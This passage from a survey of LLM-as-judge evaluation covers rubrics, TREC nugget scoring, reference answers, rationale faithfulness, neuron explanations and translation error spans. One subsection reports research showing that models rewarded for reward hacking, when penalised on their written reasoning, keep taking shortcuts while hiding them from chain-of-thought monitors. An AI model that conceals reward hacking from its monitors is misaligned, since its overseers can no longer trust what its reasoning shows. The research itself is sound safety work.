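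They also reversed the criteria and left the responses unchanged. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 17% of cases for one model's responses and 32% for another's. This test is harder to interpret, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a response that doesn't mention hospitals fails both a criterion that it recommend going to one and a criterion that it advise against going.

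Stronger judges do better but still often disagree with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three newer models agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 70 to 80% of HealthBench criteria. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated chatbot replies on a scale, the same models matched the human rating exactly 39 to 55% of the time. A baseline that gave constant ratings without reading the replies matched it 60% of the time. Any evaluation with a checklist should report a baseline like this, because a scorer can look accurate just by giving the most common verdicts.

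### Nuggets from documents

The generator of a rubric has to know what a good answer needs. For nuggets, it can read the relevant documents. *The Great Nugget Recall* tested this on the 2024 Retrieval-Augmented Generation track of TREC, where systems searched 113 million web passages and wrote answers of up to 400 words. The automatic pipeline works as follows:

1. A model judges which passages are relevant to the question.
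2. GPT-4o reads those passages in turn and keeps updating a list of at most 30 nuggets.
3. It labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is merely useful, and the pipeline keeps the top 20.
4. It then labels each nugget as fully, partly or not supported by the answer.

The main score counts only full support for vital nuggets:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

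*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 automatic nuggets, or expected facts, for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, the Atlantic trade in goods and enslaved people. Nine are vital, and two of those are nearly the same: the rulers "waged wars to capture more slaves" and "captured slaves from raids and wars". An answer that doesn't mention war loses two ninths of its score for one omission.

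The matching step can also be too strict. Another vital nugget was that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. The tested answer said that they received "gold, guns, and other goods", but GPT-4o labelled this as partial support, which receives no credit. On the 36 questions with human-edited nuggets, GPT-4o found full support for 27% of the nuggets, while human assessors found it for 36%. Stricter matching lowers all systems' scores, but it changes the ranking only if it lowers some scores more than others.

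### Ranking systems with automatic nuggets

Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, scored 45 sets of answers, called runs, on 56 questions. For 36 questions they edited automatically generated nuggets, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per question. They matched all the nuggets to the answers by hand.

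The fully automatic ranking of the 45 runs had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.887 with the ranking from edited nuggets and 0.727 with the ranking from human-written nuggets. Some of the difference comes from the human-written condition having fewer questions, since a 20-question subset of the edited condition gave 0.826. The remaining 0.1 could be chance, because the two conditions used different questions. It could also arise because assessors who edit a model's draft keep some of its choices, in which case 0.887 overstates how well the pipeline would match people working on their own.

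Agreement was much lower on single questions. The average $\tau$ between the fully automatic scores and the scores from edited nuggets was 0.490, and it rose to 0.662 when people only edited the nuggets and GPT-4o matched them.

That increase combines the effects of human editing and human passage selection, since a model chose the relevant passages in the fully automatic condition. The 0.662 comes from comparing two ways of matching the same list, so a fact missing from the list cannot lower it. Nobody matched the unedited nuggets by hand, so the errors can't be fully divided between the two steps.

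Later work fills some of these gaps. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) adds a condition that generates nuggets automatically from passages people judged relevant, which separates the choice of passages from the writing of nuggets. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) isolates the generator's effect by keeping the matching automatic and changing only the nuggets. Its generated nuggets, each a question with its answers, produced a ranking of systems from another TREC track that had a $\tau$ of 0.734 with the ranking from human-written nuggets. The other automatic methods in the comparison agreed less well with the human-based ranking.

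### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when both results are expressed in the same measure. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.490 means that the automatic pipeline agreed with people on the order of about 75% of pairs of answers to the same question. This figure can be compared with the 47 to 60% accuracy that judges reached on RubricBench with their own rubrics. The headline figure of 0.887 corresponds to 94% of pairs, but those are pairs of whole systems, with scores averaged over 36 questions.

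Averaging helps because a missing nugget may hurt one system on one question and another system on the next. The same would apply to rubrics if their errors were random. Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 70% of requests, and a judge is right 60% of the time whichever response is better. A's expected win rate under this judge is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. The standard error is 0.08 with 36 requests, so the judge could easily rank B first. With 1,000 requests it falls to 0.016, and the judge would almost certainly rank A first.

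But some of the errors on RubricBench don't look random. If generated rubrics penalise refusals of unsafe requests, a cautious system would lose to a compliant one, and adding more such requests wouldn't correct the ranking. The good system rankings in the TREC study don't rule out this kind of failure, because its questions came from ordinary web searches and its scores measured only how many expected facts an answer contained.

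Several differences between TREC and RubricBench could explain the remaining gap between 75% and 47 to 60% on single comparisons. TREC's runs came from many groups and varied in quality, while RubricBench selected pairs that mislead judges. TREC's generator also had documents to work from. TREC's standard of comparison was a human version of the same procedure, so any general weakness of nuggets affected both sides. RubricBench's standard was people's overall preference, which a checklist may not fully capture.

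In both experiments, human work on the checklist improved judgments of single answers, and the same checklist can serve every system. Editing the nuggets for 36 questions took the TREC assessors about 36 hours, while matching them to the answers from all 45 runs required nearly 23,000 decisions. TREC's 2025 track on report writing divided the work this way for its longest reports, with people curating the nuggets and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters matching them to the reports (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

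## Reference answers and rationales as the artifact

A judge with a reference answer, unlike one with a rubric, only has to decide whether two answers agree, which is usually easier than deciding whether an answer is right. But someone has to solve the problem first. If nobody has a trusted solution, evaluators often let the judge write the reference answer.

### Grading against the judge's own answer

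*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a word problem. Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and bakes a pie with 5. The judge first solves the problem and gets 17. In a second request, it receives that solution, labelled as the reference answer, and another model's answer of 11. It marks the 11 as incorrect. If the judge had also got 11, it would have approved the wrong answer.

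Suppose the judge answers a share $g$ of the questions correctly and never makes a mistake in comparing two answers. Among the questions it gets wrong, let $r$ be the share that the model under test gets right, and $m$ the share on which that model makes the same mistake as the judge. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = g + (1-g)(1-r-m)$$

With $g = 0.80$, $r = 0.25$ and $m = 0.45$, the judge's reference is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. On those 20, the judge rejects five correct answers, approves nine wrong ones, and rejects six wrong ones for the wrong reason, so its accuracy over all 100 is 0.86. The value of $m$ is based on the assumption that two models that are both wrong agree 60% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions.

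The more similar the two models are, the larger $m$ becomes. In the extreme case, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question and is graded against its own reference answers would score 100%, whatever its real accuracy. Comparing the two answers more carefully cannot prevent this, because they do agree.

### Human and model-written references

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters who writes the reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark with reference answers by GPT-4. They corrected 15 of those 40 references, which had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

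Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict and had five of the models judge the rest with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

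| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
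| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A judge's own reference raised agreement for all five models on questions the judge could answer, but for none of them on questions it couldn't. GPT-4o's kappa rose by 0.08 on the questions it could answer and fell by 0.14 on the rest, so by the break-even rule it would need to answer about 64% of questions correctly for its own references to help overall. This figure is rough because kappas for separate groups of questions don't average exactly to the kappa for the whole set. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the non-finance questions correctly, which is not far above that threshold.

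The pattern is less clear when judges grade one answer at a time. In that setting, Llama's own references lowered its agreement from 0.61 to 0.54 on questions it could answer and raised it from 0.13 to 0.23 on questions it couldn't. These changes may be noise, since the margins of error are up to 0.1.

Human references made a much larger difference, especially where the judge had failed. They also let a weak judge beat a strong one. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had kappas of 0.78 and 0.63, while GPT-4o without references had 0.78 and 0.30. These figures aren't strictly comparable because each judge failed on a different set of questions, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same advantage when both models judge the same answers.

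To test whether a reference must be written by a human or only needs to be correct, the researchers tried several references with all five judges on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with the human one, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. A human reference edited to contain a subtle mistake lowered kappa to 0.21, much worse than the 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. The researchers conclude that evaluators should at least check their references, and that checking a model's answer can replace writing one from scratch.

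The human references had an advantage over a model's answer because the annotators could see them while marking the answers. If a reference was mistaken or too narrow, it could skew both the label and the judge's verdict in the same way, and the two would still agree. The oracle-artifact ceiling in this study may therefore be somewhat too high.

Judges also approved their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. This bias was largest when they had no reference or used one they had written themselves. Human references reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

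### Does a good solver make a good judge?

Lin and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and concluded that a model's ability to judge answers is largely independent of its ability to produce them.

Their first comparison suggested the opposite. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the judges' F1 was 86 to 91% on questions they could answer and 33 to 55% on the rest. But the models under test also tended to fail the questions that the judge failed, so the second group contained few correct answers, and F1 for finding correct answers falls when they are rare. The judges were also lenient. The share of MMLU-Pro answers they marked as correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share, and this leniency looks like good judgment when most answers are correct.

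Lin and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the partial correlation between whether the judge answered a question correctly and whether it graded the other model's answer correctly, holding constant whether that answer was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 for 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset.

Calling such a correlation "weak" is misleading, because both variables can only be right or wrong. Suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and grades 80% of answers correctly. If we ignore the third variable, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that the judge grades 87% of answers correctly on questions it can answer and 63% on questions it can't. This 24-point gap matters to anyone who uses the judge, and it fits the results in *No Free Labels*.

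When the judges graded against their own answers, the average correlation rose by 0.35. This is almost inevitable, since whether such a judge grades correctly depends largely on whether its own answer is correct. The higher correlation makes judges more predictable, so evaluators can choose one by its score on the task, but it doesn't make them more accurate. On MMLU-Pro, self-written references improved F1 over ordinary step-by-step reasoning only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ between datasets and that a wrong reference can lead a judge to penalise a correct answer.

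### What a correct reference adds, and what it leaves

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a larger scale, with and without a correct reference. It has 1,000 reasoning questions from 41 sources. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect response, both labelled by at least two people. A judge sees one response at a time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Removing the reference lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other models' accuracy by 6 to 19 points. Here too, the reference mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen3-4B reached 92.0% with references, while Qwen3-235B, with almost sixty times as many parameters, reached 80.2% without them. The exception was a Llama model with one billion parameters, which couldn't do the comparison and stayed at about 44% with or without references.

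For Qwen3-32B, the remaining scorer gap was about 4 points. Many errors came from answers that matched the reference in meaning but not in form. Judges rejected unsimplified formulas and lists that gave the values in a different order. Qwen3-32B was right on 87.5% of the equations, compared with 98% of the sets.

The gap was much larger on VerifyBench-Hard, a second set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. Because 709 of the responses are incorrect, a rule that rejects everything would score 70.9%. The best models reached 87.9%, but GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Qwen3-235B 70.6%, about the same as that rule. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 54.7%, but it was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five judges whose disagreements determined the selection.

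Yan and colleagues also used several of these judges to train a small model on maths problems, rewarding it whenever the judge approved its answer. Judges that did well on the benchmark produced larger improvements, and weaker ones could make the model worse.

### References that the judge does not follow

A judge given the correct reference can still grade by what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. The judge is instructed to grade only by the reference, so it should now accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". The false answer was either a plausible alternative or a random one of the same type, such as a person who never played football.

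The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the 13 judges lost after the swap. SciQ's questions are about science, and PopQA's are mostly about people.

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
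| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

After a random swap on SciQ, Llama's accuracy was 36.2%. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, because half of the answers contradict the swapped reference. Llama must therefore have approved some of the contradicting answers. A judge that ignored the reference and graded by the real facts would score zero. Across the judges, the most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference.

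In a control where the new reference was the judge's own answer, accuracy hardly changed, so a misunderstanding of the format is unlikely to explain the losses. Accuracy also fell more for famous people than for obscure ones, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. These results suggest that judges override a reference most readily where their training left the strongest associations.

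A judge can be right to override a reference that is false. Krumdick and colleagues found cases in which a judge noticed that a reference was deliberately wrong and still graded the answer correctly. Overriding does harm when the reference is true and the judge has learned something false. The human references in the table for *No Free Labels* test this more directly, because they are correct and the results include questions the judge itself had answered wrongly. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.83 on those questions and 0.92 on the ones it had answered correctly. For Yi 1.5 34B the figures were 0.56 and 0.77, and for Llama 3.3 70B they were almost equal. Harder questions may explain part of the difference. A scorer gap remains when the judge has a gold reference, but it is far smaller with real references than the random swaps imply, and the GPT-5 results suggest that it has shrunk further in newer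 models.

### Reasons written before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before they grade, usually in the same response. Unlike a separate reference answer, this rationale can carry over mistakes from the output being graded.

In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on a small set of maths questions. It made 14 wrong judgments out of 20 with an ordinary prompt, and 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading. But it often copied an error from the answers it was grading into its own solution. When it solved the problem in a separate request, without seeing those answers, and then used its solution as a reference, it made only 3 wrong judgments. The judge and the questions were the same in all three conditions, and the last two differed in whether GPT-4 could see the answers while writing its solution.

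In the test with swapped references, reasoning first had mixed effects. The table gives the points of accuracy that GPT-4o lost after a swap.

| Dataset and swap | Standard prompt | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, plausible | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Natural Questions, random | 37.3 | 40.3 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 66.2 |
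| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 15.7 |

Lee and colleagues explain that when a reference looks absurd, written reasoning gives the judge more opportunity to draw on what it learned in training and reject the reference. A majority vote over several reasoned verdicts didn't fix this, as expected of a systematic error. A more forceful instruction to follow the reference helped on every dataset, but the judge still lost 34 points on SciQ after random swaps.

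Models trained to reason at length did much better than models prompted to reason. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ after random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. On VerifyBench, where the references are correct, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was barely more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 (95.2% compared with 94.8%). Its lead was larger on VerifyBench-Hard (86.6% compared with 79.7%). Not all of that lead is due to reasoning, because the two models also differ in other ways, but the result fits the earlier finding that an added step helps most where direct scoring is weakest.

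### Whether the verdict depends on the reasons

A rationale can raise a judge's accuracy without being the real basis for its verdict. For example, a judge might prefer an answer because it is longer but write that it is "more accurate". A reader checking that rationale would look for factual errors and would not suspect that length decided the verdict.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of whether a model's final answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake into it, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, and then had the model give its final answer. If the answer stays the same after any such change, it probably didn't depend on the written steps. The share of answers that changed varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on their reasoning.

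Another test changes the question instead of the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Both studies tested models that answer questions, but evaluators can run the same tests on judges. To test for a preference for long answers, they could pad one of two answers and count how often the verdict changes without the rationale mentioning length. They could also insert a false reason into the rationale. If the verdict then changes, the judge uses its rationale, which also makes it easier to mislead with a bad one. A judge whose verdict never changes is more robust, but its rationale doesn't explain the verdict.

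### Scoring an explanation by what it helps a reader predict

Sometimes the rationale is the thing that researchers want to evaluate. People's impressions are a poor guide, because a fluent explanation can sound convincing and be false. A common alternative is simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps a second reader to predict what the model did. The reader, called the simulator, can be a person or another model. With input $x$, explanation $e$ and the model's output as the target,

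$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}(x, e) - \text{accuracy}(x)$$

An explanation can score well on this measure just by revealing the output. If a model labels a film review as negative and explains that "the review is negative", the simulator will predict the label perfectly, even though the explanation doesn't show why the model chose it. This problem, called label leakage, resembles the one with oracle artifacts that already contain the verdict, since the simulator only has to copy the label.

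Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They first have the simulator predict the output from the explanation alone. If the prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two with equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

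Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. These raise the simulator's accuracy from 0.65 to 1.00, while the other 20 lower it from 0.40 to 0.30. The unadjusted gain is 0.26, from 0.60 to 0.86, but the adjusted gain is only $(0.35 - 0.10)/2 = 0.125$.

The correction has drawbacks. With two possible labels, a simulator will still predict the right one half the time from an explanation that tells it nothing, so half of these empty explanations count as leaking. The equal weights also give each explanation in the smaller group more influence on the score. In the example, one more correct prediction among the 20 non-leaking explanations would raise the score by 0.025, four times as much as one among the other 80. Leaking is also not a fault in itself, because a good explanation usually implies the output.

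Yanda Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by having the simulator predict the model's output on inputs other than the one explained. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Repeating the original label in the explanation doesn't help, because that label doesn't answer the new question. Predictions based on GPT-4's explanations were often wrong, and explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions.

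### Explanations of neurons

Researchers use the same idea to score explanations of a model's internal parts. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in one set of layers of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The pipeline had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation, such as "names of towns".
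2. A simulator read only the explanation and other passages, and predicted the activation on each token.
3. The score was based on the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Suppose a neuron is active on two of ten words, "Leeds" and "Castleford". With the explanation "names of towns", a perfect simulator gets a correlation of 1. With "proper names", it also predicts activity on "Joel" and "Moon", and the correlation falls to 0.61. The score penalises the broader explanation only if the passages include names that aren't towns. Passages chosen because the neuron is highly active may contain few such names.

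Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The OpenAI researchers also paid people to write explanations, and these scored poorly in absolute terms too. These low scores might mean that the simulator makes poor use of good explanations, that people can't work out what a neuron does either, or that many neurons have no short description. They found that the typical neuron responded to several unrelated things, which supports the last possibility. Someone would have to predict the activations by hand from the same explanations to distinguish this from a failure of the simulator.

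Human explanations are also not an upper bound here. In 2024 the research lab Transluce generated many candidate explanations per neuron, kept those with the highest simulator scores, and trained a small model to write similar ones. On automated measures, its explanations were about as good as a human expert's. Selecting by simulator score favours explanations the simulator handles well, which may not be clear to people or describe what the neuron does in the network. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's most confident explanations matched what the neurons do. The neurons often failed to respond where they should have, and changing their activations had little or no effect on the behaviour the explanations described.

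### What training does to a rationale

Developers also read models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut without doing the task. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger model in coding tasks, and that reading the reasoning could work far better than looking only at actions and outputs. Here, the monitored model generates the artifact and the monitor scores it.

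The OpenAI team found that penalising a model whenever its reasoning reveals a hack could produce better agents, as long as the training pressure was light. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of the paper in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough pressure learn to hide their intent. A model can avoid a penalty on the artifact equally well by no longer hacking or by no longer writing about it.

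Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

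A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of its frequency, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were later 126. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned shortcuts fell only from 89 to 80. This drop is much smaller than 61%, so the model may often have kept mentioning its shortcuts but in fewer or milder words. That change would be especially hard to detect with a monitor that relies on vocabulary.

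In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

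## Highlighted spans as the artifact

Highlighting an error takes less work than explaining it in a rationale, and highlights are easy to turn into a score. The method is most developed in machine translation, where a person or model marks the wrong words and rates how serious each error is. A formula adds up the penalties.

### From marks to a score

The standard formula comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for describing translation errors that two EU projects developed between 2012 and 2018. Markus Freitag and colleagues adapted it for research on machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). In the version that WMT (2025) published for its evaluation task, a segment (a passage of one or more sentences) with $M$ major errors, $m$ minor errors and $p$ minor punctuation errors scores

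$$\text{score} = -(5M + m + 0.1p)$$

An untranslated segment gets a fixed −25, so it beats a translation with six major errors, which scores −30.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" If an expert marks "Spanish" as a major error, "I" as a minor error and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, the score is −(5 + 1 + 0.1) = −6.1.

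The table shows what happens when a model's marks differ from the expert's. It also gives the F1 for finding the expert's spans, first with all errors weighted equally and then with WMT26's weights, which count a minor error as a quarter of a major one.

| Model's marks | Score | F1, equal weights | F1, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as the expert's | −6.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| misses "Spanish" | −1.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
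| marks "speak" instead of "I" as the minor error | −6.1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| marks "speak" instead of "Spanish" as the major error | −6.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Missing the major error changes the score by 5 points, but marking the minor error on the wrong word doesn't change it. In the last row, the score is perfect even though the model missed the only serious mistake. Unweighted F1 has a different weakness. It is higher for the model that missed "Spanish" than for the one that misplaced a minor error.

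The formula can also be wrong. To convert marks to a scale from 0 to 100, WMT26 subtracts 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, which would give this translation 85. Lavie and colleagues give it 25 in their illustration. A fixed penalty doesn't depend on how short the text is or how much of its meaning the error destroys.

Changing the penalties can even reverse a ranking. The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates each error from 1 to 4 and subtracts the ratings, so two errors rated 2 lower the score by 4 points, while one error rated 3 lowers it by 3. The paper converts ratings of 1 and 2 to minor errors and ratings of 3 and 4 to major errors. With that conversion, MQM would deduct only 2 points for the pair and 5 for the single error.

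### How well models find the errors

In *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann used a general-purpose language model, GPT-4, to mark and classify the errors in a translation. The prompt included three fixed examples but no human reference translation.

Two years later, the WMT25 competition tested error marking on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. It scored entries by character-level F1, with half credit for marking an error in the right place but with the wrong severity. The best entry, Google's GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5%. It is a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*).

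For 14 of the pairs, the organisers could also compare a second set of human marks with the first. Lavie and colleagues report an average of 47.5%, but their figures for the individual pairs average 40.0%. GemSpanEval averaged 13.0% on the same pairs, so the second human set agreed with the first about three times as well as GemSpanEval did.

That ratio is a poor guide to how far behind the models were. The human figure ranged from 12% for English–Japanese to 93% for English–Maasai, where annotators often marked whole segments as wrong, which makes agreement easy. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, add that the two sets of annotations were not guaranteed to come from different people, and any overlap would inflate the human figure.

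They also made models' marks deliberately worse and found that common measures of span agreement could reward this. Stretching the spans raised F1 when any overlap counted as a match. Deleting marks at random raised F1 when they averaged it over translations. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in MQM test sets have no marked errors, and a model that marks nothing gets full credit for each one. This may explain the results of another WMT25 entry, AIP, whose prompt told the model to mark only errors it was confident about. AIP came first among the submissions with 30.3% when F1 was averaged over translations, but scored only 11.6% when all the errors were pooled.

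Perrella and colleagues recommend pooling the errors, weighting them equally regardless of length, and giving partial credit for partial overlap. They applied this measure to older test sets in which three people had marked each translation. They used one set of marks as the standard and the other two to measure how well people agree with it.

| Test set | Human sets | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6%, 41.3% | 31.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
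| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5%, 30.0% | 29.9% (Qwen3-235B) |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7%, 38.2% | 32.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8%, 42.1% | 40.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Here the models are close to people on two of the four test sets, and newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Because the human scores are also low, much of what counts as model error is disagreement about which spans to mark.

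Human annotators also miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces RATE, a more thorough annotation procedure. Professional translators using it found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors marked using RATE. xCOMET, a model trained to mark errors, and GEMBA-MQM covered 81 to 85% of WMT's errors but only 33 to 44% of RATE's. A model scored against WMT's annotations can therefore lose precision for marking real errors that the annotators missed.

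### Right scores from wrong spans

In 2025, Lorenzo Proietti and colleagues compared scores instead of spans on the same test sets and found that automatic systems consistently matched or beat the human annotators. Perrella and colleagues suggest this contrast arises partly because a score doesn't depend on where the errors are. If a model misses one error and marks another of the same severity elsewhere, the MQM score stays the same.

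WMT25 had a similar contrast within one family of models. AutoLQA, which writes MQM-style marks, had a span F1 of 9.1%. In the score-prediction task, its agreement with people on which translation system was better was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that never sees the translation. The two entries may have used different versions of AutoLQA. Agreement on single segments was only 0.40, so the spans weren't producing good scores for individual translations.

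Averaging can hide many wrong spans. If a model misses half of all errors and marks an equal number of false ones with the same severities, its span F1 is 0.50, but its average score is exactly right. If it misses errors without marking false ones, the scores are too high, but the ranking of systems should stay the same as long as the model misses the same share of errors in every system's output.

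Someone choosing between translation systems may accept a metric that ranks them well but locates errors poorly, as some question-based metrics do for summaries. A translator who uses the highlighted spans to decide what to correct needs them to be accurate. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) measures span detection and ranking separately, and also reports recall for severe errors alone.

### When a model marks and a person scores

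In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), people mark errors and their severity, without classifying them further, and then choose a score themselves instead of using the formula. They use a special tag for omissions, because missing text leaves nothing to highlight. Unlike a debate judge who sees only quotations, they have the full source and translation, so they can consider text outside the highlights.

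Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested whether a model could do the first round of error marking. They used 207 English segments, each with 13 German translations, one of them by a human. GEMBA marked the errors, and then 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, corrected the marks and scored each translation from 0 to 100. A different group of annotators repeated the work, and about 30% of the annotators redid their own annotations two months later. The table compares this procedure to the same one without a model. The agreement figures are Spearman correlations.

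| | No model | GEMBA's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| final error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| time per span | 71 s | 31 s |
| time per segment | 58 s | 52 s |
| average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| agreement between annotators, their own scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| agreement between annotators, MQM formula | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| agreement with own earlier scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Time per span halved mainly because there were more than three times as many spans, most of which GEMBA had supplied. Time per segment fell by only about 10%.

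The higher agreement is also hard to interpret because both groups of annotators started from the same highlights and could agree on the same mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this for the formula scores but attribute the gain in people's own scores to "unified priming". That priming would bring the scores closer together even if the highlights were wrong. The assisted scores correlated more closely than the unassisted scores with separate MQM annotations of single segments, which is better evidence than the agreement.

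The highlights may also favour particular systems. GEMBA runs on GPT-4, and both GEMBA alone and the assisted annotators ranked GPT-4's translations first. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using two different models to mark errors and advise against using assisted annotations to evaluate metrics.

### Unmarked errors and false highlights

To test whether people overlook what the model leaves unmarked, Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with nonsense, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and left the nonsense unhighlighted. Annotators with GEMBA's highlights marked it in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for annotators without a model. But they scored the damaged translation lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% without a model. The highlights therefore didn't stop annotators from noticing the nonsense, which is more obvious than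 ordinary errors, but the annotators' scores reflected it less reliably.

Annotators reacted to GEMBA's failures by accepting fewer of its highlights. They accepted 84% in the document before a planted error and 73% in the document after it.

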